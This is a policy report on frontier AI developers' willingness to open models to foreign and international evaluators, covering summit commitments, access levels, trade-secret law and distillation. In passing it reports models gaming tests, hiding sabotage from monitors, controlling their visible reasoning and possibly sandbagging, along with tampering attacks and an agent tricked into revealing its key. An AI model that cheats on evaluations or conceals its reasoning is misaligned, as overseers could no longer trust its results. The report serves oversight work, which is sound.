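# Whether frontier AI developers will open their models to foreign and international evaluators

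## Who asks to test frontier models, and what counts as willingness

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. American companies build most of them, including Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (the models behind ChatGPT) and Google (Gemini). Chinese developers and the French company Mistral compete with them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) counts any general-purpose system whose performance is no more than a year behind the best available, while other definitions cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones.

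Nobody fully knows what a frontier model can do until someone tests it, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, shows why governments want that testing to happen early. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) placed the model in a simulated corporate network and told it to break in. A full takeover took 32 steps, which the testers estimated would take a human 20 hours. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed the takeover in three of ten attempts and that no earlier model had completed it. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the testers would not say whether the model could beat a well-defended one. But a government that learns of this ability before release has time to warn the people who run weak networks before attackers learn of it too.

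This explains the interest in pre-deployment evaluation, which tests a model's capabilities and safeguards (the training and filters that make it refuse dangerous requests) before customers or the public can use it. Testing the commercial version later is a poor substitute. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that the safeguards on a public product can hide the underlying model's capabilities, and that query limits can leave testers with too few trials for a statistically sound result.

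Developers run their own tests, often extensive ones, but outsiders cannot check them. Brundage and colleagues think third parties are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework", because of how self-checking has gone in other industries. A reader of a company's published results often cannot see the exact conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad finding. Inviting outside testers only partly solves this, because the developer still has a large say over the timing, the scope and what the testers may publish.

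Foreign countries have a further problem because a developer answers mainly to its home government, while its model may do harm anywhere. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that officials at Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, talked with Anthropic and learned something about how Mythos works, but had no access to test it. They had to rely on what the company told them for the rest.

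### Four kinds of outside evaluator

Some outside testing does not raise the question of foreign access. Private organisations such as Apollo Research test models for developers, and American companies deal with the US Commerce Department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as part of their home government. Requests from abroad come from four other kinds of body, and developers have different reasons to hesitate over each.

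UK AISI is the easiest case because it belongs to an allied government and has no regulatory power. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that leading developers have voluntarily let it test models before release. A company that cooperates risks an embarrassing finding or a lapse in the institute's security, but the institute cannot fine it. In return, the company gets skilled testers who may find a flaw before criminals do.

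The AI Office, by contrast, is the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and three weeks later it sent developers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, by the British defence think tank RUSI, attributes companies' reluctance to open their models to the AI Office to its power to act on any breach it finds. Experience also matters. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher quoted in The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*, called the AI Office "an unknown quantity" next to UK AISI's proven record. However, the AI Office works under a published statute, so a developer can read in advance what the regulator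 may ask for.

A rival state's testing body would face much stronger resistance, whether a Chinese laboratory asked for an American model or CAISI asked for a Chinese one. The testers' competence and good faith would hardly help, because anyone who measures how well a model breaks into networks also learns how to use it for that, and the results would interest an intelligence service as much as a safety researcher. The developer's government would probably intervene anyway. In June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models for every foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees, as RUSI recounts. That order made no exception for citizens of allied countries, so the same officials seem very unlikely to approve a request from Beijing.

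Some companies, including several Chinese developers, publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a model. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model, and a rival's testers can download them without asking permission. But the testers still get no access before release, and the developer doesn't have to help them.

The remaining kind is a body open to all states, such as a United Nations panel. Like UK AISI, it could not fine a developer, but it answers to rival states as well as allies, and a developer would have to assume that whatever it handed over might reach any of them. Such a body matters most to countries with no testing institute of their own, which otherwise depend on what a company or a foreign government chooses to tell them. A developer will probably find it much easier to give such a body a written report than a model.

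### Testing a model and using one

News reports often conflate two kinds of access that a developer can grant. Evaluation access lets outsiders test a model and report on it, while use access lets them work with the model, for example to find flaws in their own software.

Coverage of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, shows how using a model gets confused with testing it. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported in June that Anthropic would let ENISA join Project Glasswing. RUSI describes Glasswing as a programme for defenders, who use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems, which is use access. Yet Bloomberg wrote of organisations testing Mythos's capabilities, and by September The Next Web had published *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*, the latter an OpenAI model. The Next Web's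 article treated this as one of the first examples of the AI Act at work, although the AI Office, not ENISA, enforces the Act's rules on these models.

ENISA may well be running its own evaluations, but this is unclear from public accounts. The Next Web noted that neither the Commission nor Anthropic had said which configuration of Mythos ENISA had, and versions with different safeguards can give different results. UK AISI, by contrast, ran its own tests on a named model and published the scores. An agency could spend months using a model to patch large amounts of software and still have no basis for telling the public whether the model's safeguards work.

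### Promises, agreements and handovers

Evidence that a developer is willing comes in three grades, and it is easy to mistake a weak one for a strong one.

Public promises are the weakest evidence of willingness. They require little of a company when it makes them, and the company usually chooses the wording. An offer of access is equally weak until someone takes it up. The Decoder reported in *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* that a Commission spokesman praised OpenAI for "proactively offering" access but spoke only of "good exchanges" with Anthropic. The difference between the companies was real, but the EU still had no hands-on access to a model from either.

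A signed agreement is stronger evidence of willingness, because the parties have had to settle who gets what, but how strong depends on its terms. Brundage and colleagues found that developers who share non-public information with assessors usually do so under one-off contracts that the public rarely sees. Even published terms can be vague. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can follow voluntarily to show compliance with the AI Act, calls for "appropriate" access for external evaluators, and Charnock and colleagues object that it does not specify what this means in practice.

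The best evidence of willingness is that testers received a model early enough to test it properly. Charnock and colleagues describe arrangements ranging from no access before release to more than 20 business days. UK AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. That is probably enough time to run a prepared set of tests, but it leaves little time to design a new test after an unexpected result or to repeat one that failed. ENISA got access to GPT-6 Astra within about a week of the model's release on 3 September 2026. That was quicker than the months it waited for Mythos, but too late to affect the decision to release.

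### What companies promised at Bletchley and Seoul

The best-known joint promises date from two summits, and both belong in the weakest grade.

On 2 November 2023, political leaders and companies discussed how to test the next generation of models at Bletchley Park in England. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement of what they agreed, lists Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United States and Britain. The companies were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. Mistral was the only developer based in the EU. The statement lists neither China nor any Chinese company.

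The UK government announced the outcome as a move away from leaving safety judgements solely to the companies, but the agreed wording is more cautious. Governments recognised a growing role in seeing that outsiders evaluate frontier models "developed within their countries", working where appropriate with governments that have "aligned interests and relevant capabilities". Nobody defined "aligned interests", but read literally, the wording gives the United States a role in the testing of American models and gives Britain a role only as a partner.

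Countries where a company would merely deploy its model got less. Governments planned to share test results with them where they could do so safely, which would not in itself give them access to a model. One clause preserved those countries' responsibility to protect their citizens but gave them no new means of doing so. Britain used the occasion to launch the AI Safety Institute, as UK AISI was then called, and set it the goal of being ready for the following year's models. No company promised to give a model to the institute or to any other named body.

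Six months later, on 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments opened a summit in Seoul with a more detailed text, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen companies signed it, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. Zhipu was the only Chinese signatory and Mistral the only one from the EU. The others were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and xAI. Nvidia, Magic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.ai, joined in February 2025 (MLex, 2025).

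The signatories agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The framework would set thresholds for severe risk, and they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They also affirmed their commitment to external red-teaming, in which outsiders attack a model to expose its weaknesses, but the text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces in full, does not specify who those outsiders should be. Governments appear in a separate sentence, under which companies assessing risk should consider results from evaluations "as appropriate", such as those by independent third parties, "their home governments, and other bodies their governments deem appropriate".

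Under that phrase, the companies agreed to consider governments' results, but not to provide governments with models. A foreign government's institute is included only if it qualifies as an independent third party or the developer's home government approves it. The signatories defined home government by the location of a company's headquarters, so the US government would decide for Anthropic and the Chinese government for Zhipu. Read literally, the text would even require the French government to deem the EU's AI Office appropriate for Mistral, although EU law binds the company regardless. Another commitment asks companies to explain how, "if at all", outside actors, including governments, take part in assessing risk. A developer could therefore meet every commitment without giving any foreign government access to its models.

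Some signatories of the Seoul commitments did not even publish a safety policy, which they had explicitly promised to do. METR, an American research organisation that tests models, found in its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that twelve companies had published one by December 2025. Neither Mistral nor any Chinese company was among them. Publishing a policy is a much smaller step than handing over an unreleased model, so signing at Seoul is weak evidence that a company will do the latter.

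### Three obstacles

A home government can stop a developer from giving foreign evaluators a model it was willing to share. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until American officials had tested them, and Anthropic did not give the institute its Mythos 5.1. The administration had reversed the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report relayed by The Straits Times in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, would not promise that the arrangement would last, saying that a country that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", as Stan (2026) reported in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*.

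Developers' desire to protect their trade secrets is an obstacle to outside testing. Charnock and colleagues note that a tester who sees the probabilities a model assigns to its possible next words may be able to work out the model's size and parts of its design. Evaluators who work with several companies can also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

Giving evaluators access could also leak a model's capabilities. Evaluators often ask for a version without safeguards because it shows what the model can really do. A dishonest evaluator could use that version to carry out a cyberattack, and a careless one could let thieves learn how to get past the safeguards on the public version.

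## Levels of model access and what each one reveals

The risk a developer takes by letting in outside evaluators depends on what it allows them to do. An evaluator who can only type questions into a chatbot learns little more than a customer could. One who can retrain the model learns far more about its dangers, but also about how the developer built it and how to get around its safeguards. Companies that promise "access" rarely specify which kind they mean.

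Charnock and colleagues sort access to a model by depth. With black-box access, evaluators can send queries and read the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the calculations behind those outputs and permission to retrain the model on the evaluator's own data. With white-box access, evaluators can inspect and alter all of those calculations. The information the developer gives evaluators about the model and the time they have with it also matter.

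### Queries and visible reasoning

Anyone, including a rival government, can query the public version of a model, and doing so exposes nothing that the developer has not already put on sale. Public access can support fairly ambitious research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) used public models to study how far AI can speed up AI research.

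Safeguards can make it unclear what a tester has measured. In Anthropic's coding tool, when a request to Claude Fable 5 set off a safeguard, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* explains that the tool recorded the switch in a separate log, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model had done each task. Testers who used the programming interface (API) got a refusal, and had to choose between scoring it as a failure and passing the task to the weaker model. Independent testers could not evaluate the less restricted Mythos 5, because Anthropic had not released it publicly.

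If a version without safeguards fails at a dangerous task, the evaluator can at least rule out a refusal as the reason. Testing the same model with and without its filters also shows how much protection the filters give. Developers already test models without safeguards themselves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which share weights but have different safeguards, includes a test of automated influence campaigns on a version without harmlessness training. That version scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its higher tier of manipulation risk. Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated people. An outside evaluator whose version refused such requests could not have checked the score or Anthropic's judgement of it. At this level of access, the developer gives away few trade secrets but hands over a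 model that can readily be misused.

Visible reasoning, the text a model writes while working towards an answer, helps evaluators see how the model got its result, which matters most when the model cheats. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate the length of software task, measured in human working time, at which the model's success rate drops to half. The model often exploited bugs in the test environment or used forbidden strategies. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted those attempts as failures and above 270 hours when it counted them as successes, and METR did not consider either figure a robust measurement. An evaluator who failed to notice the cheating would have reported the higher figure.

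Evaluators can notice cheating more easily when they can read a model's reasoning. When METR evaluated GPT-5, an earlier OpenAI model, it had another AI review GPT-5's reasoning and found many cases of cheating. The review also helped METR judge that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025).

UK AISI, a foreign evaluator, has also had access to a model's reasoning. It compared GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning with the model's behaviour and found that monitors were significantly less reliable when they saw only the model's actions than when they read its reasoning. Forkast reports that in 76% of the cases where the model continued an act of sabotage, it reasoned about the sabotage but did not disclose it.

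However, a model's reasoning may leave things out. Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned far less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, that it was being tested. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* says this may complicate METR's fairly reassuring view of the model, since a model might notice a test without writing that down. Raw reasoning is also sensitive for the developer because a competitor could use it for distillation, or training one model on the outputs of a stronger one.

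### Probabilities, fine-tuning and internals

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or other fragment of text) and then picks one. An evaluator who sees only the pick has to ask the same question many times to find out how likely an answer is. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in a hundred attempts on average, an evaluator who asks a hundred times still has about a 37% chance of never seeing it. An evaluator who also sees the probabilities can estimate how likely that answer is by multiplying the probabilities of its successive tokens, without waiting for the model to produce it. Even rare answers matter because an attacker may be willing to ask thousands of times.

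The method works best for short answers that the evaluator can write down in advance. It is much less useful for testing whether a model can break into a network, because there are a huge number of ways to do so. The same probabilities may also let an evaluator work out parts of the model's design.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples. Evaluators use it to find out what a model could do after someone had tried to remove its restraints, since a model may have abilities it does not show when asked. METR gave four reasoning models a small amount of fine-tuning on following instructions about what to write in their reasoning. On a different set of tasks, their average success at following such instructions rose from 2.9% to 8.8%, which is still low but about three times what an evaluator limited to queries would have reported. This ability matters for safety because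 a model that can control what it writes in its reasoning is harder to monitor.

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) gives a reason to run fine-tuning tests on closed models as well as those the public can retrain. The researchers took models whose makers had tried to remove harmful knowledge or train in refusals, and attacked them both through prompts and by altering their weights or internal calculations. The success of some alterations correlated with the success of prompt attacks that the researchers had held back. An evaluator who can alter a model may therefore get some warning of how well it will withstand prompts that nobody has tried yet.

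Tampering that removes a model's safeguards may also make the model less capable. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for testing how well safeguards survive tampering, therefore measures general ability as well as willingness to give harmful answers. Without both measurements, an evaluator could mistake a damaged model for a dangerous one, or underestimate what a more careful attacker would obtain. This kind of testing also exposes the developer to more risk than querying the model does, because the evaluator's notes may amount to instructions for removing the safeguards.

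Evaluators with access to a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes between receiving a question and answering it, can look for patterns associated with lying or deliberately poor performance, even if the model's text shows neither. Charnock and colleagues report that such methods have uncovered harmful behaviour that testing through inputs and outputs missed, but that evidence comes from open models. In January 2026 they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model, so its value there was still extrapolated from open ones. Developers face the risk that an evaluator might use the activations to reconstruct parts of the model, in extreme cases even its weights. They can reduce this risk by keeping the model on their own servers and letting evaluators run approved kinds of analysis remotely.

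An evaluator with the weights themselves could do all of this without asking permission for each test or letting the developer see what it was looking for. It could also check an old result on exactly the same model years later, even if the developer had withdrawn that version. But the developer would have given away its whole product and could not be sure of getting every copy back. None of the access levels that Charnock and colleagues propose requires handing over the weights, and secure testing environments are meant to provide most of the same benefits without doing so.

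Anyone can download an open-weight model, so a British or American institute can examine a Chinese one far more deeply than most outsiders can examine Claude or GPT. *TamperBench* puts the best open-weight models only several months behind the closed ones, so what evaluators learn from them is not badly out of date.

### Documents, staff and time

Evaluators cannot answer some safety questions by examining the model alone. For instance, they may want to know whether the company's own tests gave conflicting results, or whether anyone monitors what the model does on the company's computers.

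Evaluators can find a weak argument by reading documents alone. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on automating AI research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR thought the survey was weak evidence of the overall level of risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. Querying Claude would not have revealed this problem. Two months earlier, Anthropic had given METR an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, so METR (2026) could also examine what the company had left out of the public version.

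Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but could not make such an operation hard to stop. That conclusion depends on how well each company monitors its agents as well as on how capable the agents are, so METR could not have reached it by testing the models alone.

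Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see governance records and figures on how a company allocates its computing power, and to interview its staff. The highest level on their proposed scale of assurance is an audit thorough enough to rule out serious deception by the company, which they say is not yet feasible. Anthropic took a partial step in this direction in October 2026, when it began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it was commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors. An evaluator with this level of access will see much of that material. An American developer seems very unlikely to offer the same access to a foreign official, even one from an allied country.

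Foreign evaluators have received some confidential documents, though. Charnock and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic gave UK AISI and CAISI several versions of their safety filters, along with details of the filters' design and known weaknesses. This let the evaluators aim their attacks at likely weak points instead of spending time finding them.

Limited time restricts what evaluators can do with any level of access. Charnock and colleagues think evaluators can usually find only obvious vulnerabilities in one to three weeks, and a long confidential report is of little use to a team that has no time to read it. But during a longer evaluation the developer may keep changing the model, so the released version may differ from the one evaluators tested.

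Help from the developer's staff matters for a similar reason. The software around a model, which lets it use tools and work through long tasks, can greatly change its performance. An evaluator who sets up this software badly will underestimate the model. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR a setup guide written for outside assessors, which takes a company very little work and reveals almost nothing secret. Answering an evaluator's questions for several weeks is more work, and the engineers who can answer them are often busy preparing the release.

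### The three proposed access levels

Charnock and colleagues combine depth, information and time into three access levels (ALs). They define AL1 as black-box access with minimal information, AL2 as grey-box access with substantial information, and AL3 as white-box access with comprehensive information. They intend each level to match one of the standards behind the phrase "appropriate access" in the EU's Code of Practice, but acknowledge that the Code is open to interpretation.

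| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Queries before release, including to versions without safeguards; visible reasoning; filters on or off | Everything in AL1, plus output probabilities, fine-tuning and the filters' responses | Everything in AL2, plus internal activations, unrestricted choice of training objective and full access to the filters |
| Information | Topics in the training data, the model's standing instructions and tools, statements about internal tests, details of safeguards | Everything in AL1, plus tool settings and a detailed account of how the company ran its tests | Everything in AL2, plus a breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and rules for staff access |
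| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suitable for | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the results |
| Standard in the Code | "Best practice" | "State of the art" | "More innovative" |

The main reason to give evaluators more than AL1 access is to reduce false negatives, meaning dangerous capabilities that evaluators fail to detect. Evaluators can test only a tiny share of possible inputs, so the result depends heavily on how well they write prompts. A model might also have a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, and an evaluator who never sends the trigger will miss it. Examining the model's internals might reveal the backdoor, but reading every document the company has would not reliably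 do so. Limited access can also lead evaluators to overstate the danger, because they may be unable to repeat a surprising test. A false negative is usually worse, since it can lead a company to release a model it would otherwise have held back.

Even AL1 requires more time than developers usually give evaluators. Charnock and colleagues nonetheless consider AL2 "clearly within reach", because companies can control the remaining risks with remote access, secure computing and non-disclosure agreements. This argument is persuasive when the evaluator is a private auditor or an allied institute with a reputation to lose, but much less so when it is a rival state, which a non-disclosure agreement would hardly restrain.

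### METR's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1

METR's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 shows the access a developer gave an evaluator it already knew well. Anthropic published the findings in its system card on 1 September 2026. METR is not a foreign evaluator, but a foreign institute could reasonably ask for the same terms.

METR wanted to know how far the model could automate AI research and development. Most of its evidence came from Anthropic, which supplied the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire about the model's capabilities and how the company controlled it, and let METR interview a member of the team that tracks AI's contribution to the company's research. METR also drew on its earlier work on other models and on one source it could not disclose. It supplemented this evidence with a few tests of its own, run through an API with visible reasoning over ten business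 days, half the time that AL1 calls for.

METR gave Mythos 5.1 three tests. In the first, the model did open-ended research and wrote a report. The second tested its reasoning on a dataset of conceptual arguments. The third was a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Mythos 5.1 generally beat public models, and in the training contest it did markedly better than Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5. But it fell short of experts in the research and reasoning tests, which demanded the most judgement.

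This was enough to support METR's conclusion that Mythos 5.1 was probably more capable than any public model, because METR could compare several models on the same tasks and check the pattern against Anthropic's much larger set of scores. The result of the training contest is harder to interpret because METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had trained the model specifically for similar tasks, which would make the score weaker evidence of its general research ability. Detailed information about the training, which an API does not provide, might have settled this.

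METR also judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. This seems reasonable, given the model's weaker results where judgement mattered, and the Anthropic researcher METR interviewed had the same impression. But METR inferred this from shorter tasks. Ten business days leave little time to test a model on a project of several weeks, let alone to repeat the test.

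METR also did not try to verify whether the model complied with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, and it did not estimate how much the model sped up Anthropic's work. For an earlier model, Mythos Preview, Anthropic's technical staff had reported becoming about four times as productive, while the company put the overall speedup in progress at less than twofold. METR suspected that the staff had overestimated, but it did not assess how Anthropic had arrived at the figures.

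Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 did not cross its threshold for automated research, and noted that METR's findings were consistent with this. But Anthropic relied mainly on evidence that METR could not have gathered through an API and that outsiders cannot verify: its staff's extensive daily use of the model, and an internal test. In the test, a model receives a snapshot of the company's code, logs and messages and has to diagnose real problems that Anthropic's engineers have already solved. Anthropic believes that a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored lower.

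METR's tests offered no evidence about biological weapons, cyberattacks or the strength of Mythos 5.1's safeguards. METR mentioned no access to output probabilities, fine-tuning or internal activations, so it could not show what the model might do after retraining. If the model had underperformed on purpose, METR would have had to detect this from its answers and visible reasoning. Anthropic rates the model among the most capable it has tested at controlling what it writes in its visible reasoning, and takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

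METR soon got much greater access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined one of the questions it had left open: how far AI was speeding up research at the company. Much of the confidential evidence could still be interpreted in several ways, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers could not check most of the evidence behind them.

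## What developers fear losing: trade secrets, control of findings and dangerous capabilities

A developer can redact a report before publication, as Anthropic did with METR's October assessment, but the evaluators will already have seen the redacted material. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts to list the risks of giving evaluators access. These range from theft of the model to stolen credentials and access that continues after the work has ended. The paper argues that nobody has mapped these risks well, so developers restrict access as a precaution and evaluators lack the information they need.

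Google supported that project, which covers only private evaluators and independent researchers. Government evaluators are a harder case. A company can sue a private contractor that breaks a confidentiality agreement, but a foreign state may be immune. A public body may also have to release documents when a citizen asks for them, and its findings carry official weight.

### Trade secrets

Patenting an invention means publishing it, so developers have good reason to keep their training methods as trade secrets instead. Under U.S. law (18 U.S.C. 1839), information is a trade secret only if it has economic value because competitors do not know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means, and if its owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret. The statute does not list those measures, so a court looks at what the company did, such as whether it limited access to the material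 and made recipients promise to protect it. The measures need not be perfect, and a company can show a secret to a supplier under a non-disclosure agreement without losing trade secret protection.

EU law has a very similar test. The Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 protects information if it is secret, if its secrecy gives it commercial value, and if whoever lawfully controls it has taken "reasonable steps under the circumstances" to keep it secret. Britain adopted this definition in 2018 and kept it after leaving the EU.

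Suppose a developer gives a foreign institute the design of its safety filters, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with UK AISI. A competitor later obtains the design, and the developer sues. The competitor would argue that the developer had already given up the secret by sharing it with the institute. That argument would probably fail if the institute had signed an agreement limiting who could read the documents and what they could do with them, but it might succeed if the developer had sent them without conditions.

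The US Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), which concerned pesticide data that Monsanto had given to the Environmental Protection Agency. The court said that a company loses its property right in a secret if it tells people who have no duty to keep it confidential. But if the federal government had guaranteed confidentiality and then disclosed the data, the company could claim compensation under the Constitution.

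That constitutional protection applies only against American governments, and the US statute that makes it a crime for federal employees to leak trade secrets does not cover UK AISI staff. British and European law have their own remedies, but the developer would have to rely on foreign prosecutors and courts to apply them. A foreign agency might also pass the material to its intelligence service or to an allied government, and each new reader makes it harder for the developer to argue that it kept control. If the agency belonged to a rival state, a court might doubt that any promise of secrecy was worth relying on, and handing over the material could itself look unreasonable.

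A developer that hands over documents because a law requires it is probably legally safer than one that volunteers them, since a court is unlikely to consider it careless to obey the law. This gives companies a small reason to prefer mandatory disclosure, although they have larger reasons to prefer voluntary disclosure.

Freedom-of-information laws protect most of what a company submits. An American agency may withhold a company's trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court ruled that commercial information counts as confidential at least when the company keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. The company does not have to prove that releasing it would cause substantial competitive harm. The ruling would cover documents a developer gives CAISI on those terms.

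British law, which applies to UK AISI as part of a government department, gives developers slightly less protection. Officials may withhold trade secrets and information whose release would harm commercial interests, but they have to weigh this against the public interest in disclosure. They can also withhold information a company gave them in confidence if the company could sue over its release. The EU's rules on access to documents also protect commercial interests unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure.

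These exemptions protect a company's documents much better than an evaluator's conclusions. A score that UK AISI produces by testing a model is not something the company gave it in confidence. The institute could still argue that releasing the score would harm the company commercially, but the public interest in disclosure is strongest when the score suggests that the model is dangerous.

Evaluators can help developers pass the legal test by following strict confidentiality rules. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Each unreleased model gets an animal codename, and only the researchers evaluating it can see what it writes. METR has new staff practise answering awkward questions and warns them that even confirming they lack access to a model can reveal information, because a listener can work out the rest by elimination. A developer could show a court these rules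 as evidence that it chose the recipient with care. It could ask a foreign institute to promise similar precautions, but would probably find it harder to check whether officials kept that promise.

### Distillation

An evaluator's transcripts can be valuable to a competitor even if they contain no trade secrets. Through distillation, a competitor can train its own model on a stronger model's answers to many prompts and gain some of that model's abilities, without learning how the developer trained it. The transcripts consist of such prompts and answers, concentrate on hard tasks, and may include raw visible reasoning or come from a model that is not yet on sale.

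However, one evaluation produces very little text compared with known distillation campaigns. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that UK AISI scanned about 40,000 of its past transcripts, which contained close to four million messages. That is about 100 messages per transcript. Assume that:

- an evaluation runs one model 43 times, as UK AISI did with Claude Mythos 5 in a cyber test in July 2026;
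- each transcript is of average length;
- the model wrote half of the messages, and the rest were instructions and output from tools.

The evaluation then yields 43 × 100 × ½ = 2,150 replies. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is over 7,000 times as many. Cyber transcripts are probably longer than average, but even if they were ten times as long, the alleged collection would still contain over 700 times as much text.

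A small amount of well-chosen text can still be useful, though. In 2025 a team led by Stanford researchers trained a model, s1, on 1,000 questions with reasoning written by a Google model, and s1 beat OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics. The team chose the questions carefully and started from a capable open-weight model, so the examples probably brought out abilities the model mostly had already. Still, a couple of thousand replies with raw reasoning might be worth stealing to train a narrow skill such as hacking. On the same assumptions, a thief who took all 40,000 UK AISI transcripts would have about two million replies, an eighth of the volume in Anthropic's accusation, although they would come from many models, some out of date.

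A stolen access key is a bigger threat than stolen transcripts, because thieves can use it to query the model themselves. METR lost a key in March 2026 after one of its researchers ran AI agents on a personal server (METR, 2026). A flaw in the software had silently disabled the login check, and the attackers prompted an agent to reveal its key. Over three weeks they used about $600,000 worth of access, which the developer had given METR for free. METR was used to heavy traffic and strange errors, and because it wasn't paying, it had no spending limit to stop the attackers.

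If each reply cost three cents, roughly the price of a thousand tokens from an expensive model, the thieves could have collected 20 million replies, more than the total in Anthropic's accusation. METR does not say what they used the access for, and the key worked only for public models. The same mistake with a key to an unreleased model, or to a model's raw reasoning, could do a developer far more harm.

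The US government has publicly endorsed developers' worries about distillation. On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued an advisory accusing Chinese companies of distilling American models since at least late 2024. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (Stan, 2026, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). Two of the six, MiniMax and Zhipu (which uses the name Z.ai abroad), had signed the Seoul commitments. The agencies called the activity "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" and thought the Chinese government was probably aware of it (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*).

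Chan reports that China's foreign ministry urged the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears". The commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and said that distillation was a neutral technique that American companies also use. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, reports the ministry as saying that China would take "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese AI companies. The two governments were partly arguing about different things, since the commerce ministry defended distillation in general, while the American agencies objected to unauthorised access that broke the companies' terms of use.

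The distillation methods Chan describes do not involve evaluators. Chinese developers allegedly sent requests through multiple routes and bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams to share. A company that can get millions of answers this way has little reason to steal an evaluator's transcripts, unless it wants raw reasoning or answers from an unreleased model. Distillation is therefore a good reason to limit evaluators' access to raw reasoning and unreleased models and to guard keys closely, but not to refuse them ordinary queries.

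### Control of findings

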